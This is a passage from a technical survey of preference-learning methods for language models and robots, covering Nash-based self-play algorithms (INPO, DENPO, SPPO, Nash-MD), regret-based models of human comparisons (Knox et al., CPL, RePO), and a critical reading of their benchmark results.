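d log(TN/δ) / β,

where N is the number of candidate preference models and d is their eluder dimension.

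With β = 1, N = 2, d = 1 and δ = 0.05, this bound falls below the trivial limit of T after about 190 rounds, compared with 2.4 million for greedy sampling. With β = 0.01, it falls below T after about 27,000 rounds.

BENPO needs a minimax oracle, which solves the fitted game exactly in every round, and must also search every possible response for the most uncertain opponent. Both steps are easy with three responses but impossible when the responses are all the texts a language model can write. Nan and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret without a minimax oracle.

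### Why greedy sampling can still be enough

Wu and colleagues proved a logarithmic bound for greedy sampling. This bound is consistent with the result for INPO because its factor of exp(1/β) allows for an exponentially long wait before useful responses appear.

The three-response game also bears on whether this exponential dependence is necessary, which Wu and colleagues left open. Suppose the learner considers only two preference models, the true one and one in which all responses tie. Both models fit comparisons of B with itself equally well. If the learner chooses the model with ties, its regularised Nash policy is the reference policy, so it keeps sampling B for about exp(1/(4β))/4 rounds and loses at least about ¼ in each. In the worst case, therefore, greedy sampling has regret exponential in 1/β if it chooses the wrong model when two fit equally well, whereas BENPO can avoid this.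 Wu and colleagues' simulations could not have shown this, because they used values of β for which exp(1/β) is at most about 20.

### Language models start from better policies

With β = 0.0025, the exponential in INPO's lower bound is about 3 × 10^43. Yet when Nan and colleagues ran INPO with this β, three rounds of 20,000 prompts each improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct on all four of their benchmarks. The theorem only proves that a bad enough reference policy exists, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct was evidently not one.

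In the three-response game, the reference policy would give A with probability about 4 × 10^−44 and would otherwise almost always give the same losing answer. By contrast, an already tuned model gives varied answers, some better than others. INPO's experiments sample eight responses to each of about 20,000 prompts per round, so a kind of good answer that turns up once in 1,000 samples appears about 160 times per round. The exact wording may never recur, but because the network uses the same weights for all prompts, it can learn what the good answers have in common.

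In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to the worst-case proofs for online DPO. Those proofs use a reference policy so skewed that the learner is unlikely to sample the best action even once. They therefore give little indication of how quickly learning proceeds once useful responses appear, which is when DPO works in practice.

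Kim and colleagues analyse that situation for Bradley–Terry preferences and policies that depend on a fixed set of features. They measure coverage by comparing how much the sampled responses and the target policy's responses vary in each direction of the feature space. If the first batch is larger than a threshold C, which depends on this coverage, the updated policy is close enough to the target to cover it better than the starting policy did. Its next batch is more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of C log(1/ε) comparisons, while learning from a fixed dataset sampled from the starting policy takes at least C/ε². For C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about 4,600 comparisons instead of 10 million, ignoring constants.

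This result doesn't eliminate the exponential, because C can itself grow exponentially with 1/β. But C can also be far smaller than the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for individual texts. Kim and colleagues also design a set of informative comparisons before training, which removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds.

Nan and colleagues' practical algorithm, DENPO, is weaker evidence for deliberate exploration than it first appears. It did better than INPO in their experiments, but it doesn't carry out ENPO's search for gaps in the data. To make the search affordable, they replace the alternative policy with the learner's previous policy, which leads to an explorer of the form

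π̃(y) ∝ π_{t−1}(y) · (π_t(y)/π_{t−1}(y))^(1/b),

where b is the strength of a KL penalty. They approximate it by training with a DPO loss on stored pairs, treating the response whose probability has risen more as the winner. With b = ½, a response that has just become twice as likely gets about four times its previous weight.

This explorer exaggerates the latest change in the policy, whether or not the responses are unfamiliar. It would not help in the three-response game, because with only B in the data, the stored pairs contain no evidence in favour of A, and the extra likelihood term makes B even more likely. DENPO's improvement over INPO could come from the stabilising term, a more varied set of opponents, or both, because the main comparison changes them together.

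INPO's failures in the same experiments also look different from the failure in the theorem. With the largest step size and β = 0.000625, INPO ended below the original model on every benchmark. A learner that found nothing new would have stayed at the original model's level, so this decline suggests unstable updates rather than a lack of exploration.

Deliberate exploration is more likely to matter when the starting model almost never succeeds. Xie and colleagues have in mind tasks such as finding a new proof, where a correct answer is much easier to recognise than to produce by chance. Lowering the probability of familiar answers works well in a two-answer problem because only one other answer is left, but a language model has an enormous number of alternatives, most of them nonsense. XPO's guarantee is useful for language models only if the policies the network can represent have small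 coverability, since the coverability of unrestricted policies can be as large as the number of possible texts.

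## Do people's comparisons themselves reflect regret?

The learning algorithms so far treat a comparison as a win for one side and don't model what the judge's choice was based on. A separate line of research, also known as regret-based, proposes that people respond to segment regret, which is how far a stretch of behaviour falls short of the best possible. Any method that infers a reward from comparisons must assume how rewards relate to choices, and if that assumption is wrong, the method can infer the wrong reward.

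### Two models of the same choice

Developers who train robots from comparisons usually show people short clips. The standard model assumes that people compare partial return, the reward collected during each clip:

P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = σ( Σ r_t in clip 1 − Σ r_t in clip 2 ).

The regret model keeps the logistic function but changes what goes into it:

P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = σ( regret(clip 2) − regret(clip 1) ), where regret(clip) = Σ [V(s_t) − Q(s_t, a_t)].

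V(s) is again the best total future reward from state s, and Q(s, a) is the best total if the agent starts with action a.

Suppose a delivery van pays 1 dollar for each cell it enters and earns 50 dollars at its destination, ten cells away. Its best possible total from the start is 40 dollars. A coin in the cell just behind the van refunds the dollar each time the van enters that cell.

| | Clip 1: two cells forward | Clip 2: back to the coin, then return |
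|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Best possible future reward at the end | 42 | 40 |
| Regret | 40 + 2 − 42 = 0 | 40 + 1 − 40 = 1 |

The partial-return model predicts that a person will choose the second clip 73% of the time, whereas the regret model predicts 73% for the first clip.

Knox and colleagues, who proposed the regret model in 2022, give a starker example. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and the other shows a car escaping such a crash with only a scrape. The scrape is the only penalty in either clip, so partial return favours the car that is about to crash.

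The models also treat luck differently. Partial return counts only the reward that was received, while Q averages over everything that could follow an action. Under the regret model, people therefore prefer a sensible bet that lost over a foolish bet that won.

### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues first ask which model would be more useful if people followed it exactly. They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips of a given length always lead to a reward function with the right optimal policies.

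The regret model passes this test. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only for clips in which every action is optimal, so the comparisons rank those clips highest. Together, those clips show which actions are optimal in each state. Any reward function that reproduces the comparisons must also rank those clips highest, so it must have the same optimal policies.

Partial return can fail in three ways. The first occurs only when judges never make mistakes. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0 and a gamble has equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. Judges who follow partial return rank the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss. Their ranking is the same whether the win is worth 9, which makes the gamble worse than the safe action on average, or 11, which makes it better. Judges who follow the regret model would rank both outcomes of the gamble below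 the safe result in the first case and above it in the second.

The second failure occurs even with noisy judges. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes the partial returns of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same. But if each step towards a goal originally had a reward of -1, it now has a reward of 1, and the best policy is never to reach the goal. Knox and colleagues encountered this problem in their own experiments. The third failure concerns clips of a single action, whose partial return doesn't depend on how heavily people discount the future.

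The identifiability guarantee covers only the environment in which people made the comparisons. Perfect judges would give the same regret-based answers whether a win was worth 11 or 100. But if the chance of winning later fell to one in four, the gamble would be a mistake for a win worth 11 and still a good idea for one worth 100. Noisy judges would help, since the size of the majority favoring the gamble would indicate how much better it is.

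### The delivery-game study

To find out which model describes real choices better, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the cost of each move by a dollar or two. Participants learned these amounts, drove the van themselves and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

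Each model's score was its average loss on data held back from fitting, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to a person's answer. Guessing would give a loss of 0.69, while the partial return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57%. The regret model was therefore better, but most of the variation in people's answers remained unexplained.

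A second test supports the idea that people care where a clip leads. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

The researchers also learned reward functions from the answers and computed the best policy for each. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. The regret model's advantage, at least in this small game, was therefore mainly that it needed less data. The partial return model also benefited from a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected specifically to improve its results. Without that batch, its policies did worse than random driving.

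Nothing in the study's delivery game happened by chance, so the regret of a clip was the fall in the total reward the van could earn. The results therefore can't show whether people judge the quality of decisions, as in the regret model, or only how much a clip improved the situation. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, depending on their training and on how researchers ask for their preferences.

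### Can researchers teach people to judge by regret?

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested that suspicion with three kinds of intervention, using much the same delivery game and assigning participants at random.

In the first experiment, 124 people compared clips. Some saw each clip's partial return, some saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. Although nobody was told to use the numbers, seeing either one moved people's answers significantly towards the matching model, and the answers also led to better reward functions. Developers could not use this method in practice, because they would already need to know the reward to display the true regret.

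The second experiment taught people to calculate either regret or partial return, then removed the numbers. Each group had ten people, who each made 50 comparisons. Both kinds of training brought people's answers closer to the intended model, but only the regret training produced better reward functions. The rewards learned from people trained on partial return performed comparatively poorly.

In a follow-up, researchers trained people on the delivery game and then asked them to judge clips from a spaceship game with different rewards. Only the training in partial return carried over to the new game. The regret group reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect they were tired from learning a harder calculation and then a new game. The third intervention changed only the wording of the question, which had a significant effect for some models in some settings.

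These results weaken the claim that regret describes how people naturally judge, because a display or a short course can change their answers considerably. They also let developers choose the model they want and design the task so that people follow it. The failure with the spaceship is a problem for that plan, since a developer who needs comparisons for a new task doesn't know its reward and so can't train people on it.

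### What does an ordinary reward model learn from such answers?

Most developers assume partial return, and their methods work well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. Suppose people judge by regret and a developer fits a score g(s, a) to each action in the usual way, by comparing the total scores of two clips. The fitted score then approaches not the reward but the optimal advantage,

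A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which is minus the regret of a single action. The developer, believing that g is a reward, passes it to a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

If the fit is perfect, this mistake does no harm. The largest advantage in every state is zero, so no policy can earn a total above zero, and a policy earns exactly zero by always choosing an optimal action. The optimal policies are therefore the same as under the true reward. They are also easier to find, because the score shows immediately whether an action is optimal. In the van example, the step back to the coin scores −1 at once, while the true reward for that step is 0 and the resulting loss appears only later.

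An imperfect fit can do harm because comparisons of equally long clips don't determine what constant is added to every step's score. In the van example, driving back to the coin and returning scores −1 in total. If the fit adds 0.6 to the score of every step, this two-step circuit scores 0.2, and the van can collect points forever by repeating it. If every circuit has a negative score, the van will try to end the episode, even in a task where it should continue. Treating the advantage as a reward changed performance in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids, and the direction of the change matched the sign of the best circuit's score in 73 of those 75. Choosing the action with the highest g in each state avoids the problem, because adding a constant doesn't change which action has the highest g, and it also makes reinforcement learning unnecessary.

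Knox and colleagues apply the same argument to chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of its next reply, as though the conversation ended there. If the score is a reward, this ignores the rest of the conversation. The same program is correct if the score is an advantage, because the advantage already includes the reply's effect on later turns.

The success of chatbots trained on human preferences doesn't show whether people's comparisons reflect regret or reward. When two complete answers to the same prompt end the task, the regret of each is V(x) − r(x, y). V(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels and leaves the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The two accounts make different predictions only for unfinished answers, conversations with several turns, or behaviour that starts from different situations.

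### Learning the policy without a reward

The regret model at first required a lot of computation. Regret depends on optimal behaviour, so each change to the candidate reward requires a new estimate of V and Q. In 2022, Knox and colleagues estimated these values from a prepared collection of policies, which was practical for a grid but would be difficult for a complex robot.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, removed the difficulty with the same kind of algebra as DPO. Suppose the policy pays a KL penalty at every step, and let V and Q include the penalties. The best policy in each state is then

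π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s),

and β log Z(s) equals V(s). Taking logarithms gives

Q(s, a) − V(s) = β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ).

The left-hand side is the advantage, so a policy's own probabilities determine the regret of every action. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) rewards randomness instead of closeness to a particular model, which amounts to using a uniform reference policy. The reference terms then cancel for clips of equal length. Leaving out any discounting of later steps, the loss is

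−log σ( β Σ log π(a_t⁺|s_t⁺) − β Σ log π(a_t⁻|s_t⁻) ),

with the preferred clip first. Training makes the actions in the preferred clip more likely relative to those in the other, and needs no reward model, value estimates or reinforcement learning. The undetermined constant disappears as well, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. Hejna and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons from judges who follow the regret model, the loss leads to the optimal policy. DPO is the special case of single actions from the same state, with a reference policy.

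The bonus for randomness slightly changes what "regret" means. If two actions are equally good, the optimal policy chooses each half the time, and CPL assigns both a regret of β log 2 instead of zero. Suppose one clip passes through ten states that each have two equally good actions, and another passes through ten states that each have only one good action. With β = 0.1, CPL's model predicts that people will prefer the second clip two-thirds of the time, although neither clip contains a mistake. A smaller β reduces this effect.

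With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, and some favour actions that appear in no clip. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected clip's total by a number below one. The loss then falls when both clips become more likely, so the policy stays close to behaviour in the data.

They tested CPL on six simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer. The main alternative learned a reward and then applied reinforcement learning to the same recorded data. With few comparisons, CPL did better on five of the six tasks when the robot had direct readings of its surroundings, and the two methods were about equal when it had camera images. CPL trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for the alternative, and used less than a quarter as many parameters.

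A program that calculated regret supplied the preferences for these tests, so the tests show that the algorithm works when the model of judgement is right. Results were mixed on human comparisons of simulated walking and hopping robots. On one hopping dataset, CPL scored 109 and the same rival scored 89, but on one walking dataset CPL scored 48 and the rival scored 72. Hejna and colleagues suggest the walking comparisons may not have followed the regret model, because a single person made them according to a fixed set of rules. With the human data, CPL also needed an additional model, which learned from the 100 or 500 human answers and then labelled many more pairs.

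Later work has kept CPL's use of log-probabilities. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) combines it with labels that mark each clip as safe or unsafe, restores the reference policy, and treats safety as a constraint on training.

### Who would have continued the behaviour?

Segment regret assumes optimal behaviour after each action, but the policy that produced a clip may have been far from optimal. In 2025, Cho and colleagues proposed policy-labelled preference learning, which records the policy behind each clip. Without that label, a learning algorithm can't separate the effects of the environment from those of the policy's poor later actions, so its estimate of the first action may be wrong.

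Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, adapt this idea to text. Their method, RePO, defines the regret of a token a after the text s as V(s) − Q_μ(s, a), where μ is the policy that generated the data and Q_μ assumes that μ writes the rest. This regret has two parts:

V(s) − Q_μ(s, a) = [V(s) − Q(s, a)] + [Q(s, a) − Q_μ(s, a)].

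The first bracket is the loss from choosing a. As in CPL, it equals −β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)). The second is the loss from letting μ continue instead of the optimal policy. At each later position, following μ costs exactly β KL(μ || π*) in penalised reward, so the whole formula is

regret = −β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) + β · (expected sum of KL(μ || π*) over the later positions).

The first term alone, summed over a response, gives the DPO loss. Kim and colleagues argue that DPO therefore assumes the learned policy wrote the data. They justify the second term by arguing that when people judge unfinished work, they imagine how it will continue and what else the author might have done. For example, a half-finished proof looks more promising if its author usually finishes proofs.

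Calculating the second term exactly would require generating many continuations from every position, so RePO uses the rest of the recorded response as a single sample and averages log(μ/π) over its tokens, where π is the policy in training. If μ is unknown, a variant called RePO_det assumes that μ gave every recorded token a probability of 1.

This shortcut makes the recorded policy less important than one would expect from the theory. The logarithm of μ doesn't depend on the model parameters being trained, so it enters the loss only as a fixed number for each pair. The shortcut also gives later tokens more influence, since each token appears in the averages for all the positions before it. In a 500-token answer, the last token has nearly eight times the weight of the first. RePO's gains could come partly from this emphasis on the end of an answer, where the result of a mathematics problem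 usually appears.

### How well does RePO work?

Kim and colleagues trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on comparisons that were not made by people. For general instructions, GPT-5-mini scored answers from four other models, and for mathematics, a program separated correct answers from incorrect ones. The experiments therefore test RePO as a training method, not as a description of human judgement.

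RePO beat DPO on most tests. On AlpacaEval 2, the larger model's answers won 60.1% of their comparisons after RePO and 33.9% after DPO. But Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from separate labels of "good" and "bad" and borrows its loss from a psychological theory of gains and losses, often did better still. These are other scores for the larger model, Qwen3-4B, in percent:

| | Before training | DPO | KTO | RePO |
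|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 25.4 | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.77 | 87.87 | 90.83 | 90.60 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 61.20 | 56.66 | 67.38 | 65.54 |
| Minerva (technical problems) | 19.90 | 27.21 | 25.74 | 22.43 |

With the smaller model, RePO scored slightly higher than KTO on GSM8K and MATH but still lower on Arena-Hard. KTO's results show that a method can do much better than DPO without modelling regret.

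The size of RePO's lead in mathematics is also uncertain. In the main comparison, DPO scores 56.66% on MATH with the larger model, which is below the untrained model's score. In a later experiment in the same paper, DPO scores 63.70% while RePO's score stays the same, which cuts RePO's lead from 8.9 points to 1.8. Kim and colleagues don't explain the difference. On GSM8K, DPO's score instead falls from 87.87% to 85.22%. In an additional test with five random seeds, DPO scored 56.3% on MATH, close to the lower figure, and KTO again scored higher than RePO on both MATH and GSM8K.

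Tuning may explain part of the gap. In the mathematics runs, Kim and colleagues tuned only RePO and its variant, which ended up with a learning rate ten times that of the other methods. The general-instruction runs are a fairer test because they tuned every method with the same kind of search on the smaller model. RePO's large lead over DPO there is harder to attribute to tuning.

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of unfinished answers directly by cutting the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and adding pairs in which the complete version was preferred to the shortened one. With the larger model, this raised DPO's GSM8K score from 85.22% to 88.63%, but RePO's only from 90.60% to 90.98%. They conclude that RePO has a built-in preference for complete solutions. However, RePO's extra weight on final tokens could produce the same result, whatever people imagine when they read an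 unfinished solution.

### Objections and replies

People may not know what optimal behaviour looks like. A beginner watching chess may mistake a good sacrifice for a blunder, and a learner trained on the beginner's choices will avoid it. Knox and colleagues accept this limitation and respond partly with evidence. They designed the delivery game so that bad behaviour was easy to spot but the best route was hard to find, and regret still predicted people's choices better than partial return did. That is reassuring for tasks where people can recognise mistakes, but it is little evidence about tasks that most judges don't understand. In those tasks, the method would learn the behaviour that judges believe to be best.

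The regret model also assumes a hidden reward. It is a Bradley–Terry model in which each clip's score is its negative regret. Because each clip gets a single score, the model can't represent cyclic preferences. If groups of people want different things, fitting one regret function to all their answers raises the same problems as fitting one reward function. Knox and colleagues leave open how to combine the preferences of different people.

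Finally, a model of how people judge does not guarantee anything about online learning, and Kim and colleagues note that their definition of regret differs from the one used there. CPL's theorem assumes unlimited data and judges who follow the model exactly.

The two approaches are compatible, however. An optimal policy's clips have zero regret, so if people judge clips by segment regret, those clips win at least half their comparisons against any others. The optimal policy is then a von Neumann winner, and a no-regret learner could approach it through self-play with the same judges. If people judge in some other way, CPL's theorem no longer applies, but the self-play learner would still approach a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy.

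## Do the trained models get better?

The trained models do improve on the benchmarks that researchers usually report. It is less clear that cyclic preferences or equilibria explain much of the improvement, because most of the experiments were not designed to test that.

### Preferences written by a program

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on problems where a program supplied the preferences. In the simplest test, three imaginary populations each rank three options consistently, but their combined preferences form a cycle. SPO came very close to the von Neumann winner for a range of population sizes. The alternative, which learned a reward model and optimised it, typically settled on a single option.

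Another test used a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. An episode loses to any other that ends up to 45 degrees further round the circle, and within the same slice, ending further out is better. The ideal policy therefore spreads its endpoints evenly over all directions. During training the robot swept out full circles, so its behaviour was right on average. At any one time, though, it apparently favoured one direction, and an opponent aiming slightly ahead would have beaten it. Theory predicts this circling for Hedge without a penalty.

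The remaining tests used standard simulated control tasks, with 10 random seeds each. They compared SPO with a strong baseline that used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm and a reward model that kept learning from new comparisons throughout training. When the episode with more reward always won, SPO matched or beat the baseline, even though these conditions suited a reward model perfectly. When the program gave some wrong answers at random, SPO did about as well as the baseline on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out errors over many past comparisons, while SPO scores an episode by its wins against a few recent episodes.

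SPO did better when the timing of rewards mattered. In one task the robot had to collect as much reward as possible while staying under a limit in the last quarter of the episode. The reward model scored each step separately, so it could not represent this rule, and the policies trained with it performed poorly.

### Head-to-head contests between summarisers

The Nash-MD experiments used 92,820 human comparisons of summaries to train a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters. The researchers then trained smaller language models using one or the other. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger model from Google, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each comparison between two models. The margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points.

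The best Nash-MD model beat the reward-trained model in 59.8% of comparisons, while plain self-play beat it in 48.9%. The researchers cautioned that this doesn't prove one approach is superior, because they had tuned the methods only lightly and the preference model agreed with people slightly more often than the reward model did (78% against 76%).

The reward-trained model won 99.0% of its contests against the model from which all the others started, slightly more than the best Nash-MD model's 98.2%. Testing only against that starting model would not have shown Nash-MD's clear lead in the direct contest. This matters for the later chat experiments, because their main benchmarks measure win rates against a single fixed opponent.

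The choice of judge also mattered. The self-play model scored 74.1% against the reward-trained model on the training objective, which combines the small preference model's judgments with the KL penalties. It lost narrowly when PaLM 2 was the judge and there were no penalties. The penalties account for some of that difference, but the self-play model may also have overfit to the small preference model.

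### Chat models trained with SPPO and INPO

SPPO trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds, with the small preference model PairRM as judge. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected to estimate the result if both answers were equally long, rose from 17.1% to 28.5%. Repeated DPO with the same data reached 24.2% after two rounds and fell to 22.3% after the third. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPPO raised the win rate from 22.9% to 38.8%.

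Some of this gain is possible without training. Sampling 16 answers from the original Mistral model and using PairRM to choose the best raised its score to 22.5%. SPPO's training barely raised the model's score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers to 80 two-turn questions out of ten. The score began at 7.51, fell to 7.21 after one round and finished at 7.59.

Zhang and colleagues ran a more informative comparison for INPO, training the same starting model for three rounds with either a Bradley–Terry reward model or a preference model as judge. The starting model, a Llama-3-8B tuned on example answers, scored 16.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and 10.2% on Arena-Hard.

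| | Repeated DPO | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, reward model as judge | 28.3 | 37.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, preference model as judge | 28.5 | 42.6 |
| Arena-Hard, reward model as judge | 24.2 | 34.7 |
| Arena-Hard, preference model as judge | 29.6 | 37.8 |

With the preference model, SPPO scored 32.8% and 29.2%, while INPO scored 42.6% and 37.8%, its headline results. The results with the reward model are the most informative, because a reward model's preferences contain no cycles and INPO still beat DPO by 9.3 and 10.5 points. Most of INPO's advantage therefore doesn't depend on the ability to handle cycles. Part of it may come from the loss, which aims for a fixed gap between the two answers' log-ratios, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

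Switching to the preference model gave INPO another 5.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.1 on Arena-Hard. If these gains came from handling cyclic preferences, INPO should have gained more from the switch than DPO. It did on AlpacaEval 2, where DPO gained 0.2 points, but not on Arena-Hard, where DPO gained 5.4. A simpler explanation is that the preference model was more accurate, as earlier tests of such models had found.

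The KL penalty also mattered less than its role in the theory suggests. Removing it lowered INPO's scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard by 1.0 to 2.2 points.

Tests with definite answers show smaller differences between methods. On school mathematics (GSM8K), the starting model scored 73.4%, DPO 81.3% and INPO 80.8%. On a broad knowledge test (MMLU), DPO and INPO both scored 63.1%. INPO scored higher than DPO on following explicit instructions (41.6% against 37.3%) and on avoiding common falsehoods (64.9% against 60.7%).

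### MPO, COMAL and DENPO

The evidence is less striking for methods designed to improve the final policy. Wang and colleagues report significant gains for language models trained with MPO, but the practical version of MPO uses a frozen opponent, so these gains are weak evidence for the convergence theory.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B with COMAL for up to 42 rounds on prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset. The trained model won more than half its comparisons against models trained with DPO, repeated IPO and INPO, but some other policy might still beat it.

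Nan and colleagues provide better statistics for DENPO, with three training runs for every setting. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds on 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts per round. These are the average scores:

| | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o mini as judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 28.6 | 6.64 | 36.4 |
| XPO | 47.1 | 40.8 | 6.91 | 45.3 |
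| INPO, default step size | 53.7 | 45.8 | 6.99 | 50.8 |
| DENPO, default step size | 52.0 | 44.3 | 6.93 | 50.7 |
| INPO, largest step size | 30.2 | 26.8 | 5.38 | 17.7 |
| DENPO, largest step size | 58.3 | 47.9 | 7.04 | 55.1 |

At the default step size, DENPO scored slightly below INPO on all four measures. It did better only with larger steps, which made INPO worse. At the largest step size, INPO's Arena-Hard score fell to less than half that of the untrained model, while DENPO had its best results. DENPO's tolerance of large steps is useful in itself, because developers rarely know the right step size in advance. But the runs with the largest steps also had a KL penalty only a quarter as strong, so the step size may not be the only cause.

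With each method at its best setting, DENPO led INPO by 4.6 points when GPT-4o mini was the judge and by 2.1 points when GPT-4 Turbo was. The smaller lead is only a little over twice its standard error, based on three runs of each method.

The methods also used different amounts of data and computing. For each prompt, XPO generated 16 answers, while INPO and DENPO each generated 8. DENPO trains two policies in every round, so a round took 15.9 GPU-hours, compared with 7.2 for INPO. To compensate, Nan and colleagues continued one INPO run for six rounds, which used about as much computing as three rounds of DENPO. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o mini as judge, that run peaked at 54.0% but fell to 45.6% by the end. The matching DENPO run finished at 57.9%. More computing alone therefore doesn't explain DENPO's lead, although this check rests on a single run.

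After six rounds, INPO's Arena-Hard score was 33.8%, below the untrained model's 36.4%. The convergence theorems don't rule out such a decline, because they assume exact updates and concern the training judge's preferences. The updates may have become unstable, or the model may have learned to produce responses that the training judge rates highly but the benchmark's judge does not. Tracking the training judge's scores over the six rounds would help distinguish these explanations.

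### Were there any cycles to handle?

The usual argument for the Nash target is that preferences may form cycles, so the source of the training preferences matters as much as the algorithm.

| Experiment | Training preferences | Are cycles possible? | Main judge of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | A program | Yes, by design in some tests | The program's own rules |
| Nash-MD | A preference model trained on human comparisons | Yes | PaLM 2 Large |
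| SPPO | PairRM | Yes | GPT-4 Turbo |
| INPO | A reward model or a preference model | Only with the preference model | GPT-4 Turbo |
| DENPO | A reward model | No | GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo |

DENPO's feedback came from a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, so the von Neumann winner is the answer with the highest score. The experiment can therefore show that DENPO optimises well, but not any benefit from general preferences.

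PairRM and the other preference models can produce cycles because they judge two answers together. But they may not do so often, and any cycles may come from the model's own errors instead of human disagreement. A direct test would be to collect many human judgements on the same sets of answers, find the prompts with real cycles and compare the methods on those prompts alone. SPO's three-option test did this with invented populations.

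When preferences contain no cycles, the natural baseline is a method that maximises the reward directly. The SPO and Nash-MD papers included such baselines, and the INPO paper included repeated DPO with the same reward model. Nan and colleagues compared DENPO only with XPO and INPO. Since their judge already produced scores, they could have added ordinary reinforcement learning on those scores, tuned as carefully as DENPO and given the same number of GPU-hours. That comparison would show whether a developer with a good reward model has any reason to switch to DENPO.

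### What a benchmark score measures

The main scores for SPPO, INPO and DENPO do not come from human judges. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo usually judges the model's answers against its own, so a high score means that GPT-4 Turbo often prefers the model's answers. A model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, as in the DNO experiments, has an advantage in this test.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same model. Before any further training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 22.9% on AlpacaEval 2 in the SPPO experiments and 24.8% in INPO's table. Nan and colleagues measured 28.6% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and 34.8% with GPT-4o mini. On Arena-Hard, the same model scored 21.2% in INPO's table and 36.4% in Nan and colleagues' table, which used a different judge. These differences are larger than most gaps between rival training methods, so only comparisons within one experiment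 mean much.

A high score on one benchmark doesn't imply general ability. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with INPO beat Claude 3 Opus 42.6% to 40.5% on AlpacaEval 2, but Claude 3 Opus led 60.4% to 37.8% on Arena-Hard, which has more technical questions.

AI judges also tend to favour long answers. In the SPPO experiments, the average answer grew from 1,676 to 2,163 characters during training. A publicly released model trained with DPO on the same prompts averaged 2,736. The DPO model's win rate was 30.2% and SPPO's was 31.0%. Correcting for length widened the gap, with DPO at 26.4% and SPPO at 28.5%, which is some evidence that SPPO's gains depend less on length. But another DPO model, trained for the SPPO experiments, averaged 2,189 characters, so DPO doesn't always lead to much longer answers.

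The benchmarks are also old and narrow. Arena-Hard's opponent is a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, and AlpacaEval 2's opponent dates from November of that year. MT-Bench has the longest exchanges of the three chat benchmarks, at two turns. The language models trained in these chat experiments have at most 8 billion parameters. Swamy and colleagues did most of their work on SPO at Google Research, and Zhang and colleagues developed INPO during an internship at Tencent AI Lab, but neither paper describes training a commercial product.

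### Measuring the gap itself

The theory guarantees a small duality gap, which a win rate against one opponent doesn't measure. A model could beat GPT-4 Turbo most of the time and still lose to another policy almost every time.

Researchers have calculated the gap exactly in small games, as Wang and colleagues did in Kuhn poker. For a language model, the calculation would require finding the best possible opponent among all policies, and nobody can search them all.

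Contests between trained models give a lower bound on the gap. In the Nash-MD experiments, the strongest of 13 opponents beat the reward-trained model 59.8% of the time, so that model's gap without a penalty is at least 0.098. The bound for self-play is 0.092. None of the opponents beat the best Nash-MD model more than half the time, but an opponent outside the set might.

Researchers could obtain a better bound by freezing the finished model and training an opponent to beat it. Even then, the opponent may fall well short of the best possible one, so its failure to beat the model would be only weak evidence that no opponent can. In the Nash-MD experiments, a model trained only to beat the starting model scored 93.3% against it, while the best Nash-MD model, which was trained for a different objective, scored 98.6%.

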